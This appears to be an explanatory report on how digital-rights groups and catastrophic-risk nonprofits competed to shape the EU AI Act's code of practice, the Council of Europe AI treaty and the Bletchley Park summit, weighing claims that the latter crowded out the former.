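# Rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits in the drafting of international AI rules

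## Who are the two camps, and which AI texts did they try to shape?

In the early 2020s governments began to write international rules for artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and published an accompanying code of practice in 2025. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. A series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced joint declarations. Officials negotiated these texts and companies lobbied over them. Nonprofits also tried to influence what the texts covered, and fell roughly into two camps.

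Rights groups work on AI mainly through human rights, equality, labour, privacy, consumer or child protection. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits work mainly on severe, large-scale dangers from advanced AI, such as loss of human control over it or its use to engineer a pandemic. Some rights groups have complained that catastrophic-risk nonprofits, a few of them very well funded, gained seats and influence at their expense. Whether that is true depends partly on what each organisation asked for and what a "seat" meant in each negotiation.

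### Rights groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of mostly national digital-rights organisations, is the hub of the rights camp in Brussels. Besides AI, it works on secure networks, state surveillance and the regulation of online platforms, according to the MacArthur Foundation, a US philanthropy. Its staff named their priorities for the AI Act in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*. Chander chose bans on predictive policing and on certain uses of AI in migration, because racialised people would suffer most from these practices. Jakubowska chose a ban on harmful biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public spaces.

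Other members of the camp have broader mandates and make similar demands. ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, wanted the AI Act to ban all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Amnesty International published *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* as the EU institutions opened their final negotiations on the Act. It listed harms that AI already causes: surveillance in public, predictions of who will commit a crime, violations of the right to claim asylum, and automated decisions about welfare, schooling and jobs. Fanny Hidvégi, Europe policy manager at the international digital-rights organisation Access Now, said in *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, a press release carried by the news site Scoop, that the aim was not an AI law as such but "an effective instrument to protect people's rights".

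These organisations often act together. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* records that 115 of them issued a joint statement on the draft AI Act in 2021. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, wrote it with seven others, including the European Disability Forum and the criminal-justice charity Fair Trials. The statement called for outright bans on several uses of AI, including, according to the signatory Statewatch, social scoring, remote biometric identification in public places and emotion recognition. The camp generally wants such limits in the law itself. After the Act passed, *Packed with loopholes*, an article on the European Civic Forum's site, objected that it left too much to the Commission's discretion, secondary legislation and voluntary codes.

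### Catastrophic-risk nonprofits

The best-known organisation in the other camp is the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit founded in 2014 with offices in Brussels, London and Washington. It makes grants and lobbies on existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It favours binding limits on the most powerful AI systems.

The Future Society, which works in the United States and Europe, has a wider brief. Its profile on the jobs site Idealist, *The Future Society*, describes advising decision-makers on everything from laws to voluntary standards, with catastrophic risk as one concern among several. The group published five recommendations for improving the third draft of the EU's code of practice.

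CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is a newer Paris organisation that began with training camps and also teaches university courses on AI safety. Its aims had become more political by 2026. In a recruitment notice that spring, CeSIA said it wanted to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, including defined risk thresholds, disclosure required by law, and evaluation that does not rely on the goodwill of AI companies.

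ControlAI, a campaign group, focuses even more narrowly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Its *Campaign Statement* asks the British government to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers backed ControlAI's call to treat superintelligence as a security threat. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

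Both camps want binding law. Rights groups tend to ask for limits on uses of AI, such as police scanning faces in a public square. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits tend to ask for duties on the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, and want many of those duties to apply before a model is released.

### How observers divide the field

The division has been drawn by outsiders as well as by the organisations themselves. Early in 2025 Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described the participants in the drafting of the EU's code in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*. She sorted civil society roughly into three groups:

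- "effective altruists or long-termists", who wanted strong safety measures for frontier models and warned of existential risk;
- traditional organisations for consumers or human rights, more concerned with privacy and fundamental rights in the shorter term;
- rightsholder organisations, which represent the owners of copyrighted works and wanted strong rules on disclosing what material went into training a model.

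Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and long-termism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in that choice. Not everyone Caroli's label covers would accept it. The label can also mislead about timing, since Fortune's report on ControlAI's campaign put human-level general AI as little as three years away. "Catastrophic-risk nonprofits" is therefore the safer name.

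Caroli saw all of civil society pressing for stricter and more detailed obligations while industry pushed back. She did not describe the three groups as rivals, but their demands differed. Long-termist organisations wanted outside experts to assess every one of the riskiest models before release, which companies resisted. Rights groups and rightsholders had more to gain from the longer transparency section in the second draft.

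The split predates the code and was already present in the making of the AI Act. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, a European Consortium for Political Research paper by Lisa Sophie Fenner of the University of Amsterdam, analyses the policy and campaign documents of civil society organisations in Brussels. Traditional digital-rights groups presented fundamental rights as the most pressing issue for the Act, while newer groups that specialised in AI argued for measures against existential risk. Fenner attributes the difference to the institutional, organisational and financial circumstances in which each group works.

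That explanation is plausible, though documents of this kind are better evidence of what organisations chose to stress than of why. Age and specialisation also do not always predict which camp an organisation belongs to. AlgorithmWatch specialises in automated systems and is younger than the Future of Life Institute, yet it is clearly one of the rights groups.

### Organisations that fit both camps or neither

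Several organisations in these negotiations are hard to assign to either camp. The clearest example is the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), based in Washington. It has worked with the rights camp. In 2023 it reviewed civil society's capacity to help implement the AI Act for the European AI & Society Fund (2023), which finances rights-oriented work. But when CAIDP commented on the first draft of the EU's code, it made requests typical of each camp. It asked for the code to name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk and for risk assessments of all general-purpose models before deployment.

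The Ada Lovelace Institute in London studies how data and AI affect people and society, including through biometrics and public services, and how governments should test and regulate the most capable models. Pour Demain, a think tank active in Switzerland and Brussels, works on the governance of general-purpose AI but is neither a digital-rights organisation nor a campaign focused solely on extinction risk. The Centre for Future Generations, also in Brussels, covers advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. In *Strength in small numbers*, it describes joining one coalition that includes Access Now and another that had a speaker from EDRi at its launch.

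Some individuals also have ties to both camps. Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's-rights charity 5Rights Foundation, is on ControlAI's list of parliamentary supporters. Any count of "rights" and "catastrophic-risk" seats at a meeting therefore involves some judgement about where to put such people.

### A declaration, a treaty and a code

The texts that the camps tried to influence differ in who writes them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

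A summit declaration is a statement by governments that creates no legal duties. The host country usually drafts it, and officials from the attending states negotiate the wording until their governments are willing to endorse it. It matters politically because it records which dangers governments have agreed to focus on, and later negotiators can cite it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. Delegates from member states and some non-members, such as the United States, negotiated it in a committee set up for the purpose, and governments had the final say on every line. The convention affects companies only through the measures each state takes domestically, and it has no court of its own.

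The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) can be understood only alongside the AI Act, which is binding EU law. Among other things, the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models.

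Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The definition of systemic risk is broad enough for both camps to find their own concerns in it. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) paraphrases it as covering reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, to security, to fundamental rights, or to society at large.

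The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code spells out measures that would satisfy them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

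Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft as full signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

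The Commission can no longer formally approve the Code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, a power that older accounts, including Marcelin and Apraxine's, mention. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed that power in July 2026 when it replaced the relevant paragraph of the Act. The Code still offers a standard that the regulator has accepted as adequate, which is a good deal more than a summit declaration offers. If the drafters left a risk out of the Code's mandatory steps, the Act might still cover it, but a company following the Code would have much less specific instruction for dealing with it.

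### Grades of participation

"Taking part" in these negotiations could mean anything from sitting in the audience to writing the text. No general EU law sets out how institutions must consult civil society, and summit hosts make their own arrangements. Rights groups complain about the gap in EU law in EDRi's version of *Packed with loopholes*. It is useful to distinguish five levels of participation.

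| Grade | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invited guest | Attending, and speaking where the host permits | Nonprofits at an AI summit |
| Observer | Following the talks and sometimes commenting, without a vote | Civil society organisations in the Council of Europe's committee |
| Written commenter | Sending in views, which the drafters may use or ignore | Respondents to the AI Office's consultation before the Code's first draft |
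| Working-group member | Seeing each draft, questioning the chairs and commenting on the text | Participants in the Code's plenary |
| Appointed drafter | Deciding what the next draft contains | The Code's chairs and vice-chairs |

For the Code, the AI Office opened the fourth grade to about a thousand participants. They could join any of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and companies' internal governance, and comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs and vice-chairs then combined the comments into a new draft. They were unpaid volunteers chosen by the AI Office, which required that they have no interests that could compromise their independence.

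The term "independent expert" covered people in both of the last two grades. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, was an independent expert in the Code process but is not named among the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) who presented the third draft. Individual experts could also join more easily than campaigning organisations. A civil society organisation had to be present in the EU and show that it represented a group the Code would affect. Academics, independent experts and organisations admitted for their expertise needed only to demonstrate relevant knowledge, and could come from anywhere.

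The companies had a different status under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and other industry "may support the process". In practice, providers could join the working groups like everyone else, and they also attended separate workshops with the chairs during each drafting round.

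## What does the crowding-out charge claim, and what would prove it?

The charge that catastrophic-risk nonprofits crowded out rights groups combines three claims, about seats at meetings, framing (which dangers a text treats as its subject), and money and attention. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Seats

The seats claim rests on three premises: places for civil society were scarce, catastrophic-risk nonprofits held some of them, and the host would otherwise have given those places to rights groups. The third premise is the hardest to check. A fixed quota for civil society, a waiting list, or an official's account of choosing one organisation over another would support it. An attendance list alone would not, because it doesn't show who would have come instead.

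A rights group might also lack a seat for reasons that have nothing to do with other nonprofits. The host may have wanted a small meeting, or one mainly for companies. Companies may have lobbied for their own sessions. Governments may have closed the talks to protect security information or their bargaining positions. Secrecy is fairly easy to tell apart from crowding out, because catastrophic-risk nonprofits that were also shut out can't have taken a rights group's place.

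In a hypothetical meeting with 100 seats, the host gives 10 to civil society, of which 4 go to catastrophic-risk nonprofits and 6 to rights groups. Governments, companies and academics fill the other 90. To work out how much of the rights groups' shortage those 4 seats could explain, we need to know how many seats rights groups should have had.

| Fair number of seats for rights groups | Shortage | Most that the 4 seats could explain |
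|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% |
| 20 | 14 | 29% |
| 30 | 24 | 17% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that rights groups would have received all 4 seats. That is reasonable if the host had set aside 10 seats for civil society. But if the host had refilled the 4 seats in the same proportions as the rest of the room, rights groups would have gained only 4 × 6/96, or a quarter of a seat. A rights group that wanted 30 seats should therefore complain mostly about whoever allocated the other 90.

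The count also doesn't measure who decides which risks are discussed. A host may settle the agenda months before sending invitations, and an adviser can help write it without holding a civil society seat. Some of the officials and academics in the other 90 seats may share the nonprofits' priorities. If the agenda covers only loss of control and engineered pandemics, giving rights groups all 10 civil society seats would not add facial recognition to it.

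### Framing

For the framing claim to hold, a text must give catastrophic risk a central place and present harms (damage that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance) a lesser one. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits, or people they fund, must have caused this, and the text must be one that would have addressed present harms more fully without them. The best evidence would be a revision, made after a nonprofit's submission, that added the nonprofit's wording and removed something about rights. A new chapter on pandemics would not be enough, since the drafters could add it without removing anything.

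Much can depend on how "safety" is defined. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and bias under the heading of safety. California's SB 1047, the bill that prompted Wang's article, used the word mainly for catastrophic harms from the largest models. Early definitions may also be hard to change. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warned that AI policy would become more rigid as framings and interests settled.

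A narrow text can also have causes other than nonprofits. The host government may choose a narrow scope. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the British government precisely defined the scope of the Bletchley summit as the safety of models at the research frontier. Companies may lobby for a focus on future dangers because rules on present harms would cost them more. The legal scope of a text can matter too. The third draft of the EU's Code moved several rights risks to an optional list, and part of the dispute was over whether other EU laws already dealt with them. They did not, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Anyone who blames nonprofits for such a change has to show that the legal argument was not the real reason.

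### Money and attention

The third claim assumes that funders, journalists and lawmakers have limited money and attention, that catastrophic risk took a larger share of it, and that rights groups were therefore less able to shape the texts. A foundation that ended a grant for work on discrimination in order to pay for work on extinction risk would be clear evidence. Experiments can test whether reading about one danger reduces concern about another, and funding totals can show whether one budget shrank as the other grew.

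Large grants to catastrophic-risk work do not prove that money was diverted from rights groups. A donor worried about human extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, not a digital-rights network. Rights groups also attribute their difficulties to other causes. The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) blames a wider deregulatory push in the EU for reversing protections against high-risk uses of AI. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* objects to the AI Office's slowness in setting up an advisory forum that the AI Act requires. Without the forum, the letter says, influence depends on established networks and proximity to Brussels, at a time when funding is uncertain.

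Companies can also shift attention internally. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from current systems. That looks more like diversion than most of the examples critics give, but company managers made the decision.

### Who makes the charge, and whom do they blame?

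Several versions of the charge appeared in the autumn of 2023. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, examined the members of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which it said was driving the agenda of the Bletchley summit. It attributed the focus on existential risk to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". It noted, for example, that the researcher David Krueger had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely aligned with effective altruism, and asked why the government had not chosen experts with a different outlook. It also objected to Google's funding of the research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, another taskforce member. These connections are worth disclosing, but The Citizens did not show that Krueger or Bengio altered the agenda.

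Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published the same month, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, called the influence covert. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress might legislate on AI only once, and asked what it should do with that one chance.

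Horizon's director replied that the programme did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. However, Politico found a 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. This is fairly good evidence of access to American lawmakers but weak evidence about a European code or an international treaty.

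Brian Chen, policy director of the US research institute Data & Society, complained about framing. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, took up a suggestion that "AI safety" names a community more than a concept, and wrote that this "well-funded, well-connected group increasingly sets the terms of popular debate". Some people on the other side accept part of the criticism. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that some people working on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms (quoted in *Jack Clark on the realities of AI policy*). A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that those people feel ignored and minimised too.

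Other complaints name companies and don't mention nonprofits. Statewatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* contains a statement that EDRi coordinated and almost 120 organisations signed. The statement opposed a clause that would have let developers decide for themselves whether their systems counted as high-risk, and Statewatch blamed "big tech lobbyists" for the clause. Euronews (2025) reported a similar complaint about the Code from two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, who said large technology companies had better access than civil society.

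There seems to be no published count of how many complaints name companies or public institutions and how many name catastrophic-risk nonprofits or their funders. In formal statements about European rules, the first kind appears to be more common and carries far more signatures. The second kind comes mostly from individual academics, journalists and single organisations. Many critics blame both companies and nonprofits, arguing that companies welcome talk of extinction because it postpones rules on products they already sell. If they are right, a company may have used its influence to advance a nonprofit's argument, and removing the nonprofit might have changed little.

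### AlgorithmWatch's argument against long-term risk narratives

The most developed statement of the charge by a rights group is AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention given to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities like a human's.

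1. **Determinism.** Many people in the debate treat AGI as inevitable. Policymakers then ask how to align it with human values, when they could be asking what kinds of AI a society wants and who should build them. AGI becomes a constraint on policy instead of one of the outcomes that policy might promote or prevent.
2. **False precision.** Longtermists compare dangers by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. Because the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a small chance of extinction outweighs any present harm. Yet the probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, and not from observed frequencies.
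3. **An illusion of neutrality.** Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so putting it first appears uncontroversial. But the method favours harms that are easy to count. It has no good place for the view that a basic right is a limit on what anyone may do, which benefits elsewhere cannot buy off.
4. **Influence.** Companies and politicians like this way of thinking because it does not threaten current business models. Wealthy funders spread it by paying for research and for staff close to lawmakers.

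Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives will remain at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other".

To illustrate the second step, suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would then be worth 10 billion lives (0.01 × 1 trillion), more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this calculation will find it hard to justify spending time on biased welfare software instead.

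This is a serious objection to one philosophical position, but catastrophic-risk nonprofits can call for regulation without holding that position. If advanced AI could cause a disaster within a few years, protecting people alive today is reason enough to act. Loi and colleagues come close to granting this in a note, where they call it appropriate for AI companies to prioritise tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The main remaining dispute is therefore about loss of control.

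The other steps have problems too. The paper's example of pessimistic determinism is an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down, which suggests he thinks it can be stopped. The complaint about probabilities is fair, but governments have to plan for unprecedented events even though these have no observed frequencies. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human-rights violations through democratic erosion to civilisational collapse and call it comparably plausible to AI misalignment, but they have no frequencies for that path either. They also acknowledge that the supposed bias against such complicated paths needs empirical research.

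The paper's main example of influence is a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with US senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. The paper does not identify anything the fellow changed. Its case about framing and resources therefore rests on reasoning and American evidence, and it does not claim that anyone took a rights group's seat in Europe.

### Does severity justify priority?

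The most direct reply available to defenders of catastrophic-risk work is that some dangers deserve priority because they are so severe and cannot be undone. A parliament can repeal a discriminatory rule and compensate its victims, at least in part, but no one could be compensated after human extinction.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, put a moderate version of this in terms of risk management. They place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their tentative illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely and has a lower overall impact. Both call for a response in proportion to the risk. They compare AI to a chemical company, where a competent board would both prevent spills this year and prepare for a future in which the whole business model fails.

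The grid does not settle whose probability estimates are right. Sætra and Danaher admit that existential risks are very hard to assess, and that choosing which risks to put on the grid is partly political. Some critics would refuse to start the exercise. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Harms other than extinction can also be irreversible, since a person wrongly deported to a dangerous country may die there. And even if severity justifies putting catastrophe in the first chapter of a text, it does not justify leaving discrimination out.

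### Can the agenda grow?

Another reply is that the camps are not competing for a fixed amount of anything. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to see near- and long-term issues as disconnected. Policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about the future should care about them. People working on present problems could also use the forecasting done by those focused on the long term.

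In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the distraction claim more formally by reconstructing it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. The researchers found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the investment boom, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Extra money could in any case support work on both kinds of risk. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral verdict, though readers can check its reasoning. The paper also does not test the seats claim, because the argument it reconstructs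 is about executives and politicians and does not mention places at a meeting.

Some evidence suggests that a safety agenda can widen. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), rights groups cited the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI to support their objections to the Code's third draft. That report treats biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual deepfakes as established harms.

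But an agenda that can grow over ten years may be fixed during the week of a negotiation. This is Venkatasubramanian's worry about having one shot. Sætra and Danaher also allow that the critics have a real argument if regulatory attention is scarce. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh show that each camp has reasons to read the other's work, but those reasons don't help a chair choose between amendments when there is time for only one.

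### Do both camps need the same legal powers?

Stix and Maas proposed that the camps cooperate without resolving their differences. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people who disagree about fundamental reasons still agree on a particular measure. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. In AI policy, they suggested norms on publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, action against disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. One camp might support that protection for the sake of privacy, and the other because such systems could let a regime entrench its values permanently.

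They acknowledged that an agreement of this kind may break down as soon as a new question exposes the underlying disagreement. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, it may end in a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything, so they recommended tying any agreement to concrete policies.

Research on the academic field gives this proposal some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found substantial overlap in concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. They used a language model to classify how each paper dealt with the divide between the fields, and 95.4% of the papers did not engage with it. Only 32 tried to discredit the other side, and only 59 tried to connect the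 two. Academics are not lobbyists, so this is weak evidence about behaviour in Brussels, but it suggests that ignoring the other camp is much more common than attacking it.

Shared powers may still leave rights groups dissatisfied. Chen feared that uniting everyone under the label "safe AI" would reduce politics to audits, evaluations and reporting, with no room to challenge surveillance or the treatment of workers. The power to inspect models also doesn't determine what inspectors look for, so a regulator could test every model for help with bioweapons and never test for racial bias.

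Lazar and Nelson would change that list. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying the risks of an AI system together with the social systems around it. On this view, rights groups belong inside AI safety. The proposal addresses the complaint about framing better than a narrow agreement does, but it does not set priorities among harms when time or money runs short. Some people reject the wider definition outright. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund called it absurd to treat human extinction and the diversity of generated images as one subject.

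## Who was left out of the Bletchley Park summit, and did later meetings do better?

When Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the argument over what "AI safety" should cover also became an argument over who should be invited. Rights groups objected to the agenda and the guest list in two open letters, one mostly from organisations outside the summit and one from people attending it. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the United Nations held its own first AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. A fair comparison has to cover who the host invited, what was on the agenda and what the final text promised.

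### Why the British government kept the summit small

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, and a few narrower systems that could also be dangerous. The summit would focus on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government acknowledged that AI also raised risks of bias, misinformation and mass automation, but thought that other forums were better placed to handle them. It pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, as well as Britain's own plans for regulation.

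Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave another reason in a speech the week before. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, he said nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. Sunak wanted governments to agree the first international statement on such risks. He also said Britain would not rush to write laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

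The government planned for about 100 participants. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped organise the summit for Sunak, said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that he wanted a focused meeting. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that many start-ups and investors had asked to come. Clifford said the only companies he would admit were those "building the most powerful models", so that others could scrutinise them. He expected a rough split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

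The argument about duplication had some force, since the Council of Europe was negotiating its AI treaty at the time. But none of the other forums attracted as much press attention, which was part of what rights groups wanted. The argument about space looks weaker in hindsight. The UK government put attendance at about 150 in the chair's statement after the summit, 50% more than it had planned. The rule about companies also proved flexible. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry organisations on the published list, 34 of them technology companies. They included Sony, Salesforce and Palantir, which were not known for building the most powerful models.

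### The guest list by camp

The UK government published the names of the organisations at the summit but not of the people they sent. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 guests: 27 governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 industry bodies, and 46 organisations under "academia and civil society". Most of the 46 were universities, learned societies, research institutes and think tanks. The remaining nonprofits fall roughly into the following groups.

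| Camp | Organisations on the Bletchley list |
|---|---|
| Rights groups | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
| Catastrophic-risk nonprofits and a major funder | Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Both or neither | Ada Lovelace Institute, Collective Intelligence Project, Concordia AI, Partnership on AI, RealML, Responsible AI UK |

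Some of these placements are debatable. The Ada Lovelace Institute and RealML could join the first row, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, could join the second. So could Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour but was on the industry list. Depending on these choices, rights groups had four to six places and catastrophic-risk organisations had six to eight.

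The claim about seats has some support, because catastrophic-risk nonprofits had at least as many places as rights groups despite being a much smaller field. But six to eight places is only 5 to 7% of the list, while industry had a third. There is also no evidence that the government would otherwise have offered those places to rights groups. The list counts organisations, so it does not show whether a large company brought more people than a small nonprofit.

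The choice of rights groups may have mattered as much as their number. All four in the first row are American. EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International, Privacy International, Liberty and ARTICLE 19 were missing, as was every trade union. ARTICLE 19 called the guest list "far from inclusive" and suggested that the government had picked its guests carefully because it was expanding police surveillance. ARTICLE 19 was guessing at the motive and offered no account from anyone involved in the invitations.

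### Whom did the two letters blame?

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the first letter, addressed to Sunak and released on 30 October 2023. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed, according to its press release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, by Adam Cantwell-Corn. The signatories included union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States, and most of the absent rights groups named above. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, although both had places at the summit.

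The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They objected to a "closed door event" that spent too much time on remote existential risks and neglected present harms such as algorithms that fire workers, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They wanted those most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table", and argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

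Critics mostly blamed companies and the government. The letter's signatories complained that frontier systems were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape AI's future. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group accused the government of excluding critics and letting businesses set its agenda. Amnesty International said that the agenda favoured the technology industry. None of them named a catastrophic-risk nonprofit in these statements, but they did attack the focus on existential risk, which those nonprofits had promoted. The letter is therefore more direct evidence of an objection to the summit's focus than of a complaint that those nonprofits had taken other groups' places.

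The second letter came from inside the summit on 1 November. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed it to 11 organisations, and others have repeated that figure, but the copy in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) has 12 signatories. The seven organisations are the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The five individuals are Alondra Nelson, Camille François, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake.

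This group asked for more specific measures than the first. It wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, and give regulators new powers to punish violations. It also wanted research that informs policy to be clearly independent of industry. The signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not represent everyone whom AI affects, particularly people outside the Global North.

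The surprising signatory is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. At least one organisation from the catastrophic-risk camp therefore joined rights groups in asking for attention to present harms. The other catastrophic-risk nonprofits on the guest list did not sign. One signature is not an alliance, but it makes Bletchley harder to describe as a contest between the camps.

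The second group's criticism was again mostly about companies. Its members warned against treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that the summit's focus might distract policymakers from harms to people's rights. Schaake, of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, said companies should not be allowed to capture the process. Okolo, of the Brookings Institution, noted that the main conversations left out harms to data labellers, the workers who prepare AI training data.

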